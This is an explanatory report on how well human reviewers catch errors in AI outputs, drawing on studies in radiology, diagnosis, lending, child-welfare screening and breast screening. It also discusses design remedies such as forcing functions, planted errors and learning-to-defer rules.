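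| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists graded more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. At these rates, inexperienced radiologists would grade about 62% of the last 40 mammograms correctly, and very experienced ones about 71%. The fake AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time, so the very experienced radiologists would barely improve on its accuracy, and the inexperienced ones would do worse than it.

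The experiment is a limited guide to hospitals because the radiologists were not using a real tool, and a product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would be unlikely to reach a clinic. A lower error rate would not necessarily help reviewers catch a larger share of errors, though, since rarer errors are harder to catch. A more serious problem is that these figures compare how radiologists performed when the suggestions were right and when they were wrong, but not how they performed unaided. Part of the gap therefore comes from the help radiologists got from right suggestions, rather than from being misled by wrong ones.

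*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been with no advice. Some of them must therefore have abandoned answers they would otherwise have got right.

#### A trial with a language model

Language models give reasons that a doctor can check, which might reduce such errors. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, that tested what happens when those reasons are wrong. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well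 as the usual references. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14 percentage points for reasoning and 18 for diagnosis.

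These averages understate the harm done by a wrong recommendation, because three of the six recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If the cases were equally hard and the doctors matched the control group on the three with sound advice, they scored about 62% on the other three. Some doctors may not have seen the errors, because only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

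The trial is small, and GPT-4o was already an older model. The researchers also planted the errors, which may have been easier or harder to notice than the ones a model makes by itself. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own. It does show that a model's errors can still mislead doctors who have taken a course in critical evaluation. A study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, found that suggestions from language models helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased suggestions took away much of the benefit.

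#### Does it matter who answers first?

Part of the effect may be anchoring, the influence of the first answer a person sees on their later judgment. In the trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney specialists gave their own diagnoses before seeing GPT-5's, and they almost never abandoned a correct answer after a bad suggestion. Participants in the mammography experiment and the Pakistani trial did far worse. Committing to an answer first may have made the specialists less likely to accept good suggestions as well as bad ones.

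This comparison can't isolate the effect of order, because the doctors, cases, models and kinds of error also differed. Everett and colleagues varied the order within one trial, and the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did slightly better. Anchoring on the AI's opinion helps when that opinion is usually right. To measure the harm when it is wrong, a trial would have to vary both the order and the correctness of the advice.

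Evidence from real consultations also suggests that doctors don't simply copy what an AI gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot with notes from consultations without it. A classifier could barely tell them apart, and the notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. But the chatbot's assessments may often have matched what the doctors would have written anyway, and similar notes don't show that anyone caught its mistakes.

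### When overseers know that the AI discriminates

The doctors in the medical experiments did not know which recommendations were wrong. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which people had been told what was wrong with the AI. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to.

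The applicants were real people from an earlier stage, in which 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes and decided in a game how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI to predict who would do well. A "generic" AI could use gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. A "fair" AI received neither.

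Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had the fair one and a third had the generic one. The instructions warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much weight it gave to gender and nationality. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had solved or how much the applicant had paid back.

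The warning made no detectable difference to how much the professionals relied on the AI. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, which discriminated. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women and became less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants from their own country.

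The professionals did not follow the AI very closely, so automation bias is a poor explanation for this. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The peer-reviewed paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* concludes that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Participants often overrode the AI, but their overrides did not remove its discrimination.

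In signal detection terms, the professionals had a low threshold for objecting but little or no sensitivity to whether the AI was fair. They may still have noticed the problem. The generic AI was the more accurate of the two on the training data, at about 91% against 85%, though the researchers had no separate test data to confirm this. Because pay depended on performance and not on fairness, participants could understand the warning and still have a financial reason to take the AI's advice. Of the four conditions for an effective overseer, they may have lacked fitting intentions rather than knowledge.

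#### What company norms did

Gaudeul and colleagues report that overseers often go along with an AI's biases when these fit their organisation's norms and aims. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, similarly states that professionals often put company interests before fairness. This finding comes from interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers who had taken part in the experiment. They saw their role as representing their employer and did not say they were willing to challenge its guidelines.

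The experiment did not vary company norms, so it can't show how much they affect decisions. But the interviews suggest why telling staff to look out for discrimination may achieve little. An employee who thinks her employer prefers a certain type of applicant has no reason to treat the AI's preference for that type as an error. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been correct. Without that feedback, a reviewer can't learn whether her threshold is too high or too low.

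### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

The main field evidence that reviewers can resist a machine's errors comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20 by the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home or reported again. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss cases with the highest predicted risk of removal.

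The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed incorrect data into some of the scores. Using records up to December 2017, De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the screeners should have seen and compared them with the ones they actually saw. The fault offered a rare opportunity to study false risk scores in real cases of suspected abuse, because ethics boards would be unlikely to approve an experiment that showed them deliberately.

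The screeners took the tool into account. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score was in the top band, up from 58% of equivalent cases before. But they did not follow it blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case or otherwise accepted the family for services in more than half of the investigated cases with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners had picked out families with a real need.

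They were less successful when the tool overestimated the risk. For most displayed scores, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. They made a visible correction only in the highest band, where the tool marked cases as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss. They investigated 66% of all cases in that band and 57% of those placed there by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a similar asymmetry among judges in Maryland. When sentencing recommendations for violent offences were wrong, the judges tended to accept those that were too low but discount those that were too high. Reviewers may need less evidence to object to one kind of error than to another, and a single figure for how many errors they catch would not show that difference.

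Even in the positive result, the screeners had limited sensitivity. If investigating a case counts as objecting to a score that was too low, their hit rate of 60% and false-alarm rate of 30% give a sensitivity of about 0.8, well below the 1.9 in the worked example. The comparison is rough because the screeners were deciding which families to visit, not looking for faulty scores, and a visit can be justified even when a low score is correct.

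The screeners may not have noticed any errors. They had listened to the call, and they could open the county's records, where the family's history was correct even if the tool had misread it. A screener who formed her own view of the case and gave the score some weight would have investigated more of the cases the tool had scored too low, without suspecting a fault. This is encouraging for review, because it means a person can correct a machine's mistake without recognising it, provided that her judgment draws on something the mistake has not affected.

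Many reviewers lack this advantage. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had the full text of each case but could not question the patients. A bank employee who sees only an applicant's score and the AI's summary of the file has no other information that could reveal an error in that file. The screeners also had time to look through the records and the authority to disagree, though they sometimes needed a supervisor's signature. The tool gave them a number without reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that listing the data behind each score might have exposed the fault, but might equally have persuaded screeners that they no longer needed to open the records.

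The kind of task may have mattered too. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a fact to find, while people more often reject an algorithm's advice when it predicts human behaviour. The hiring and lending experiment and the hotline both fit this pattern. The kidney specialists don't, since they were making diagnoses and mostly erred by rejecting good advice.

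Because the study looked at past decisions, it can't show which of these conditions made the difference. One of them was also temporary. The screeners had learned to judge calls before they had scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues could not say whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

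## Ways to make human review catch more errors

The hotline screeners could resist wrong scores partly because they had listened to the call and could form their own view of it. Designers can try to give all reviewers a similar independent view by having them record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt a quick, habitual response at the moment of decision and make the person think. Medicine and aviation already used them, for example in checklists or a rule that doctors must consider another diagnosis before settling on one.

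### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a lower-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions but misjudged the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

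In one design, participants answered alone and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, participants also worked without AI, or with a suggestion and an explanation that appeared straight away. The results for picking the right ingredient were:

| | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct over all meals |
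|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but participants still did much worse than people without AI on meals where the AI was wrong. Over all meals there was no significant gain, because participants also rejected more good suggestions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants were correct about 67% of the time with a forcing design and 72% without one. By the same rough estimate, their sensitivity to whether the AI was right rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so the designs made people better at telling good suggestions from bad as well as more likely to object.

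These gains and losses roughly cancel out when the AI is wrong a quarter of the time. If the percentages shifted by the same amounts with an AI that is right 95% of the time, participants would fix about 10 more of the AI's errors per 1,000 answers but spoil nearly 50 more of its right answers. A hospital therefore has a better case for using forcing designs where a missed error does far more harm than a needless objection, or where it knows the tool is often wrong.

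The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is not evidence that answering first works better than a short wait. Answering first also takes the most work, because the reviewer does the whole task herself and then compares the results. But it gives the hospital a record of her answers before and after she saw the AI's, which shows how often the AI led her to abandon a correct answer.

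Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to do better on wrong AI suggestions when using the designs they liked and trusted less. The average differences in liking and trust were small and not statistically significant, though a prompt that people tolerate in a 15-minute experiment may frustrate them over a hundred cases a day. People who enjoy demanding mental work gained more from the forcing designs. When the AI was wrong, the share of meals for which they chose both the right ingredient to replace and the best substitute rose from 2% to 11%. The rise for other people, from 3% to 6%, was not statistically significant.

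*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies such prompts to the plans that an AI writing assistant makes before it starts work. It cautions that too much disruption can add to people's mental load and make them perform worse.

### Explanations that are quick to check

Explanations often make people accept more of an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, even though they should help reviewers notice faulty reasoning and reject answers based on it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes this pattern in earlier experiments where people and the AI were about equally accurate. The pattern would also fit the pooled finding that explanations are associated with more augmentation but not with more synergy. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely study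 each explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If it takes as long to check an explanation as to do the task, many people will accept the answer. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80% of the time, and some participants also saw the path it proposed. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

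Highlighting the path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 squares wide), where following a line was much easier than finding the way out. It made no detectable difference in small and medium-sized mazes. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, because participants had to trace them through the maze themselves. In a small follow-up, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In another experiment, participants relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

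The mazes are a favourable case because anyone who sees the line cross a wall knows that the answer is wrong, and the researchers made sure that the line always revealed the mistake. A highlighted region on a head scan is nearly as conclusive when the tool raises a false alarm, since the radiologist can look there and see a harmless calcification. When the tool misses a bleed, there is no highlighted region to check, so this kind of explanation does little against omission errors.

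To check the reasons a language model gives for a diagnosis, a doctor has to compare each statement with the patient's record, which may take as long as making the diagnosis herself. Linking each statement to the relevant line of the record would make checking faster, but she could still overlook a finding that the model left out.

### Showing how sure the AI is

Reviewers can use confidence scores to decide which outputs to check most carefully. Suppose a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and marks 200 outputs as uncertain, including 35 of the errors. About one in six marked outputs is wrong, compared with about one in 53 of the rest. A reviewer who concentrates on the marked outputs will find errors more often, which also makes the work less dull. But the other 15 errors are in the unmarked outputs, and she now has a reason to pay less attention to those.

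The benefit of marking low-confidence outputs for a reviewer depends on whether the tool is less confident when it is wrong. If 50 of 1,000 outputs were wrong and the tool marked 200 at random, it would mark only about 10 of the errors, and the marks would only distract the reviewer. A hospital can check this by comparing past confidence scores with known outcomes, and it should repeat the check whenever the tool or its patients change.

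Even an informative confidence score may not change what people do. In one condition of the meal experiment, a message gave the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference on any measure of performance between this condition and the explanation alone. One online experiment with a simulated AI is not conclusive, but it is a reason to test a display on reviewers before relying on it.

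### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

An organisation can plant errors to find out how many its reviewers miss, which the remedies above don't measure. Airports do this with baggage screeners, using a system called threat image projection. While a screener checks X-ray images of real bags, the software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into one of them. It then displays a message confirming that she correctly reported a fictional threat or showing her what she missed. The airport gets a record of her performance, and she gets feedback that she would almost never get from ordinary bags.

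A hospital could do the same with an AI tool by slipping scans with known diagnoses and deliberately wrong AI outputs into the radiologist's worklist. Some of these outputs should report a bleed that isn't there and others should miss a real one, since reviewers may be better at catching one kind of error than the other. The software must remove each planted case before it can affect a patient's treatment.

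Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors. The catch rate is 80%, but 50 cases are a small sample, so the true rate could well be higher or lower. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of planted errors and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

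A reviewer who catches 40 out of 50 errors has a catch rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. At 160 out of 200, the same rate has a narrower interval, about 74% to 85%. A manager should not rank a reviewer who caught 40 out of 50 above one who caught 35, because chance could easily explain the difference.

The hospital also needs the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted error. If she catches 80% of the planted errors and objects to 5% of the correct outputs, her sensitivity is about 2.5. If her catch rate later rises to 90% while her false-alarm rate climbs to 12%, she has mainly lowered her threshold for objecting, and her sensitivity has hardly changed.

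Planted errors may also help reviewers detect real ones by making errors less rare. The rational reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.9, who considered both kinds of mistake equally harmful, caught only 7% of errors when 1% of outputs were wrong. If the hospital adds 500 planted errors to her 10,000 outputs, nearly 6% of what she sees is wrong. She should then catch about 30% of the planted errors and about 30% of the real ones, as long as she can't tell them apart and cares equally about both. Her needless objections would rise from about 4 to about 76, and she would have 5% more cases to review. This calculation assumes an ideal reviewer, and real reviewers may respond less.

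The gain disappears if reviewers learn to recognise the planted errors. An inserted image may have unnaturally sharp edges, or an invented diagnosis may be more absurd than anything the tool would produce. Reviewers would then score well on the test while missing as many real errors as before. The tool's real past mistakes work better than invented ones, and someone outside the review team should choose them and replace them regularly. The hospital can also check what share of planted errors reviewers catch against their share of the real errors found in a later audit. A much higher share for planted errors suggests that they are too easy or that reviewers have learned to spot them. Even good planted errors only cover kinds of error that someone already knows about.

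### Letting the AI check the person

Another approach is to have the person do the work first and the AI check it for mistakes. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the case of a four-month-old boy with a fever and a blocked nose at a clinic in Nairobi. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. An alert from the AI tool recommended checking his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

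The tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, the network of clinics that hosted the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues. It runs whenever a clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means the tool found no problem. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can still keep her original decision.

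*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. For the others, it ran unseen in the background, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from.

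Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. They made one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The result for ordering tests was the least certain, with a confidence interval from 1% to 19%. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, though this should have affected both groups equally.

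In the software's first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left them unresolved almost as often as those who couldn't, and the 4% reduction in treatment errors was not significant. Penda then made the tool faster, adjusted the alerts, had respected colleagues coach the other clinicians, and told clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who couldn't. The reported benefits therefore come from the tool and the campaign together.

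The alerts were also imperfect. The raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert on the diagnosis, and in 21% of those that ended with a green tick. A clinician who assumes a green tick means the diagnosis is right would therefore miss many errors. In the later trial by Agweyu and colleagues, experts rated 42 of 1,000 red alerts as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Comparing staff by how many alerts they leave unresolved gives them a reason to follow even the unsafe or inappropriate ones.

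#### Who ran the study

Penda built AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI funded the 2025 study, helped to analyse and report it, and selected the doctors who rated the visits. The authors came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much that interest could have affected the main comparison, but it could still have affected choices such as what to measure and emphasise.

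The later trial is a useful check because none of its authors lists an affiliation with OpenAI, though three work for Penda. The Gates Foundation funded it, according to Michigan Public. The trial also found better records, but no significant drop in treatment failures and no difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure.

In both studies, raters judged written records, which the tool also checks. Some of the improvement may therefore be in how clinicians document visits rather than how they treat patients. The trial also can't rule out a benefit to patients, because detecting one would take about 139,000 people, according to co-author Bilal Mateen in Michigan Public's report.

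Reversing the order clearly helps with attention, because an alert points to a specific problem and the clinician doesn't have to search hundreds of correct outputs for a rare error. It also keeps her practising the task. However, the AI saves her no work, so an organisation that bought it to handle more cases with the same staff would gain little, even though the software cost only about 4 US cents per patient in the trial.

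### Time, workload and the authority to refuse

Reviewers need time to use any of these methods. If a careful check takes three minutes, one person can review 120 outputs in six hours. If 300 arrive, she has 72 seconds for each, which is too short for a careful check even with explanations or prompts. The organisation then has to hire more reviewers, accept delays or decide openly which outputs nobody will check. Njeri's team in Nairobi may see five or six patients an hour, which leaves 10 to 12 minutes for the consultation, the notes and any alerts. Gaube and colleagues say that oversight depends on organisational factors, including clear responsibilities and the time available for review.

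The co-design study *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* shows how reviewers react when they have too little time for the task. Twelve psychologists and computer scientists with experience of marking student work had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking every answer themselves. They soon found this was impossible, and described feeling frustrated, bored or useless. Some said they would have finished the job in their free time because they felt responsible for the students' marks.

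The participants then designed software they would rather use. They wanted to sort the answers to focus on unusual ones and on students just below the pass mark, and to see which kinds of question the AI marked badly. One group separated finding errors from correcting them, to avoid slipping back into marking. Some added reminders to take breaks or stop after a set time. From these ideas and existing research on job design, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* derives twelve design considerations, including varied work, a clear role, feedback, a manageable load, and some freedom over how and when to check.

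Some suggestions would change the kind of oversight as well as the working conditions. Two groups removed the button for accepting each mark because it encouraged them to review everything. That makes the work more bearable, but marks then take effect without anyone approving them, so the person is no longer in the loop for each student. Others wanted the AI to look and talk like a colleague, which could increase bias, according to the study. The study did not measure how many wrong marks participants caught, with or without their improved designs, so its twelve points are ideas to test.

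A reviewer also needs the authority to reject an output without first proving what the right answer is, and to hold back cases she has not had time to check. Otherwise her signature shows only that the output was shown to her. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight without such authority can create an illusion of control. Managers can weaken even formal authority by setting targets that count every delay against her.

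Planted errors can help an organisation set a reasonable workload limit. Suppose a hospital's reviewers catch 160 of 200 planted errors when they check 20 AI diagnoses an hour, but only 120 of 200 when they check 40. The catch rates are 80% and 60%, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. If 1% of the AI tool's diagnoses are wrong and reviewers catch real errors at the same rates, they will miss 4 errors per 1,000 diagnoses at the faster pace instead of 2. The hospital can then weigh two more missed errors per 1,000 diagnoses against the 25 hours of reviewer time that the faster pace saves.

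## Dividing cases between people and AI

An organisation that can't check every output carefully can choose which cases a person sees. The AI decides some cases by itself, people decide others, and the two work together on the rest. For example, a bank might let software approve small, routine loans, send unusual applications to a loan officer, and show her the software's assessment only for the largest loans. No person reviews the routine loans, so the number of bad decisions depends heavily on how the bank sorts the applications.

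### When to send a case to a person

A deferral rule can come from a comparison of costs. Let *q* be the AI's chance of being wrong on a case and *h* the person's chance of being wrong on the same case. An error costs *L*. A review costs *r*, which covers the person's time and any harm from the delay. The expected cost is *qL* if the AI decides and *hL* + *r* if the person does, so the system should defer when

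*qL* > *hL* + *r*

Dividing by *L* gives the threshold:

*q* > *h* + *r*/*L*

Suppose an error costs 1,000, a review by a person costs 20, and the person is wrong 3% of the time. Deferring to the person has an expected cost of 50, made up of 30 for errors and 20 for the review. The AI's expected cost reaches 50 when its chance of error is 5%, so the system should defer above that point. Deferring saves 50 on average when the AI's chance of error is 10%, but adds 30 when it is 2%. Between 3% and 5%, the person is more accurate than the AI, but the expected savings from fewer errors are less than the cost of the review.

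The threshold moves as the figures change:

| Cost of an error | Cost of a review | Person's error rate | Defer when the AI's chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 200 | 20 | 3% | 13% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 3% | 3.02% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 12% | 14% |

In the last row, the person is weak at this kind of case, so the AI should keep the case even when its answer is quite doubtful. If some errors do more harm than others, such as a missed bleed compared with a false alarm, the expected harm of each party's errors replaces *qL* and *hL*.

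The same comparison works with more than two options. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), each expert has a fee and an expected loss from errors, and the best rule is to pick the expert with the lowest total. A hospital could compare a junior radiologist, a senior radiologist and the AI this way. A radiologist who sees the AI's answer would count as another option, with its own error rate.

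### Learning the rule from both parties' errors

An older method, rejection learning, has the AI hand a person any case where its confidence falls below a fixed level. This treats the person as equally reliable on all of those cases. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly*, which also accounts for which cases the person gets wrong. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is inaccurate on a type without pigment. Rejection learning would send those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising that type, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

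To learn such a rule, the software needs past cases with the correct answer and the person's own decision. Training adjusts the AI's predictions and the deferral rule together, and counts the AI's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it defers. Minimising that count directly is computationally hard, so researchers replace it with a smoother function. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, did this by treating "defer" as one more answer the model can give. For a case with the correct answer *y*, their function is

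−log *p*(*y*) − *m* log *p*(defer)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each answer, and *m* is 1 if the person was right and 0 if she was wrong. Training therefore pushes the model towards the correct answer on every case, but towards deferring only on cases that the person got right.

Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimizing the function gives the best possible rule, which is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the AI's best answer. This is the cost rule when reviews are free, and they also show how to add a charge for each review. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) credits them with the first function for this problem with such a guarantee. The guarantee assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the best rule and that there is enough data to find it.

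Training the model together with the rule for deferring to a person helps most when the model is too simple to learn everything, because it can specialise in cases where the person is weak. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on photographs in ten categories, using a simulated person based on labels that real people had given. The simulated person was right 95.2% of the time. With learned deferral, the AI classified about half of the photographs itself, and together they were right 96.3% of the time. A simpler method, which trained the AI separately and then compared confidence levels, reached 95.1%, no better than the person alone.

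A hospital that buys a finished tool may be unable to retrain it. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) presents a two-stage method for this case, which leaves the existing predictor unchanged and learns only when to defer and to which person or model.

#### The data problem

Few organisations have the records that this training needs. A hospital would need cases that its doctors decided without the AI and for which it later learned the true diagnosis. This excludes many patients who went home and never came back. Once the AI starts deferring some cases to doctors, they also stop deciding the cases it keeps, so the hospital no longer learns how well they would have done on those. It could keep learning by sending a small random share of those cases to doctors.

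Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to err in some of the same ways. Pooling makes data easier to collect, but the resulting rule is based on an average doctor and may send a case to one who is unusually bad at that kind of case. Both papers tested their methods largely on simulated decision-makers, so their results are better evidence that the mathematics works than that a hospital would benefit.

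Letting a classifier defer some cases to a person can also make the combined system less fair than either would be alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with a classifier for offensive tweets and a simulated moderator. The classifier's false-alarm rate was about 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets, while the moderator's was 3 points higher. When the system deferred by comparing confidence levels, the gap grew to about 45 points. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not significantly reduce this gap.

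### Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions

Showing people an AI's prediction on every case makes sense if they use it well. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well 227 professional radiologists used AI predictions when reading chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw an X-ray by itself, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI had learned from X-rays alone. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each reading with the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

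By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not significantly improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history improved their accuracy by 4%, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

The average hid both gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI's prediction when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was in the uncertain middle range. They also took about 4% longer with the AI.

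#### Two mistakes in weighing the evidence

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source, using the model

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(odds from own reading)

where the evidence is also on a log scale. Someone who combined the two correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1, with the AI's evidence counting only what it added to her own reading. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

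The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow leads both a radiologist and the AI to put one patient's chance at 40%. That makes the odds six times as high as those for an average patient. If the AI has picked up nothing but that shadow, the radiologist should stay at 40%. If she treats its prediction as new evidence and gives it full weight, she multiplies the odds by six again and ends up at 80%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she ends up at about 53%, which is still too high.

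This explains how people can neglect an AI and still be misled by it. A radiologist whose only mistake was giving the AI too little weight would gain less than she could from its predictions, but she would not do worse than without them. Double counting can make her do worse.

#### Why one party should decide

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction and a cost of $10 for each human reading. They focused on airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs. If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI alone should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should take part in up to 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues therefore favour giving most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than both. In their meta-analyses, Vaccaro and colleagues also found tentative evidence that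 dividing tasks helps.

The recommendation depends on radiologists continuing to weigh the evidence badly. If they combined it correctly, the best assignment would have them use the AI's predictions in many more cases. Participants studied only 50 example predictions before they started, and months of practice with feedback might teach them more. Already, 48% of them did better with the AI. The AI was also a research model from 2019, and a more accurate one could change the split. The researchers calculated the best assignment from experimental data but did not test it, and radiologists who know they receive only doubtful cases may read them differently.

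### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Sweden has tried a division of work between radiologists and AI on a large scale. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found and the workload. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of mammograms at each score, and the score set the number of readers:

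| Risk score | Approximate share of mammograms | Who read them |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 70% | One radiologist |
| 8–9 | 20% | One radiologist, with AI marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | 10% | Two radiologists, with AI marks on suspicious areas |

Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the marks were hidden at first, and Hernström and colleagues told radiologists to turn them on only at the end of a reading. For the riskiest 1% of mammograms, they told radiologists to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. When a software failure left 342 women without a score, their mammograms went to standard reading.

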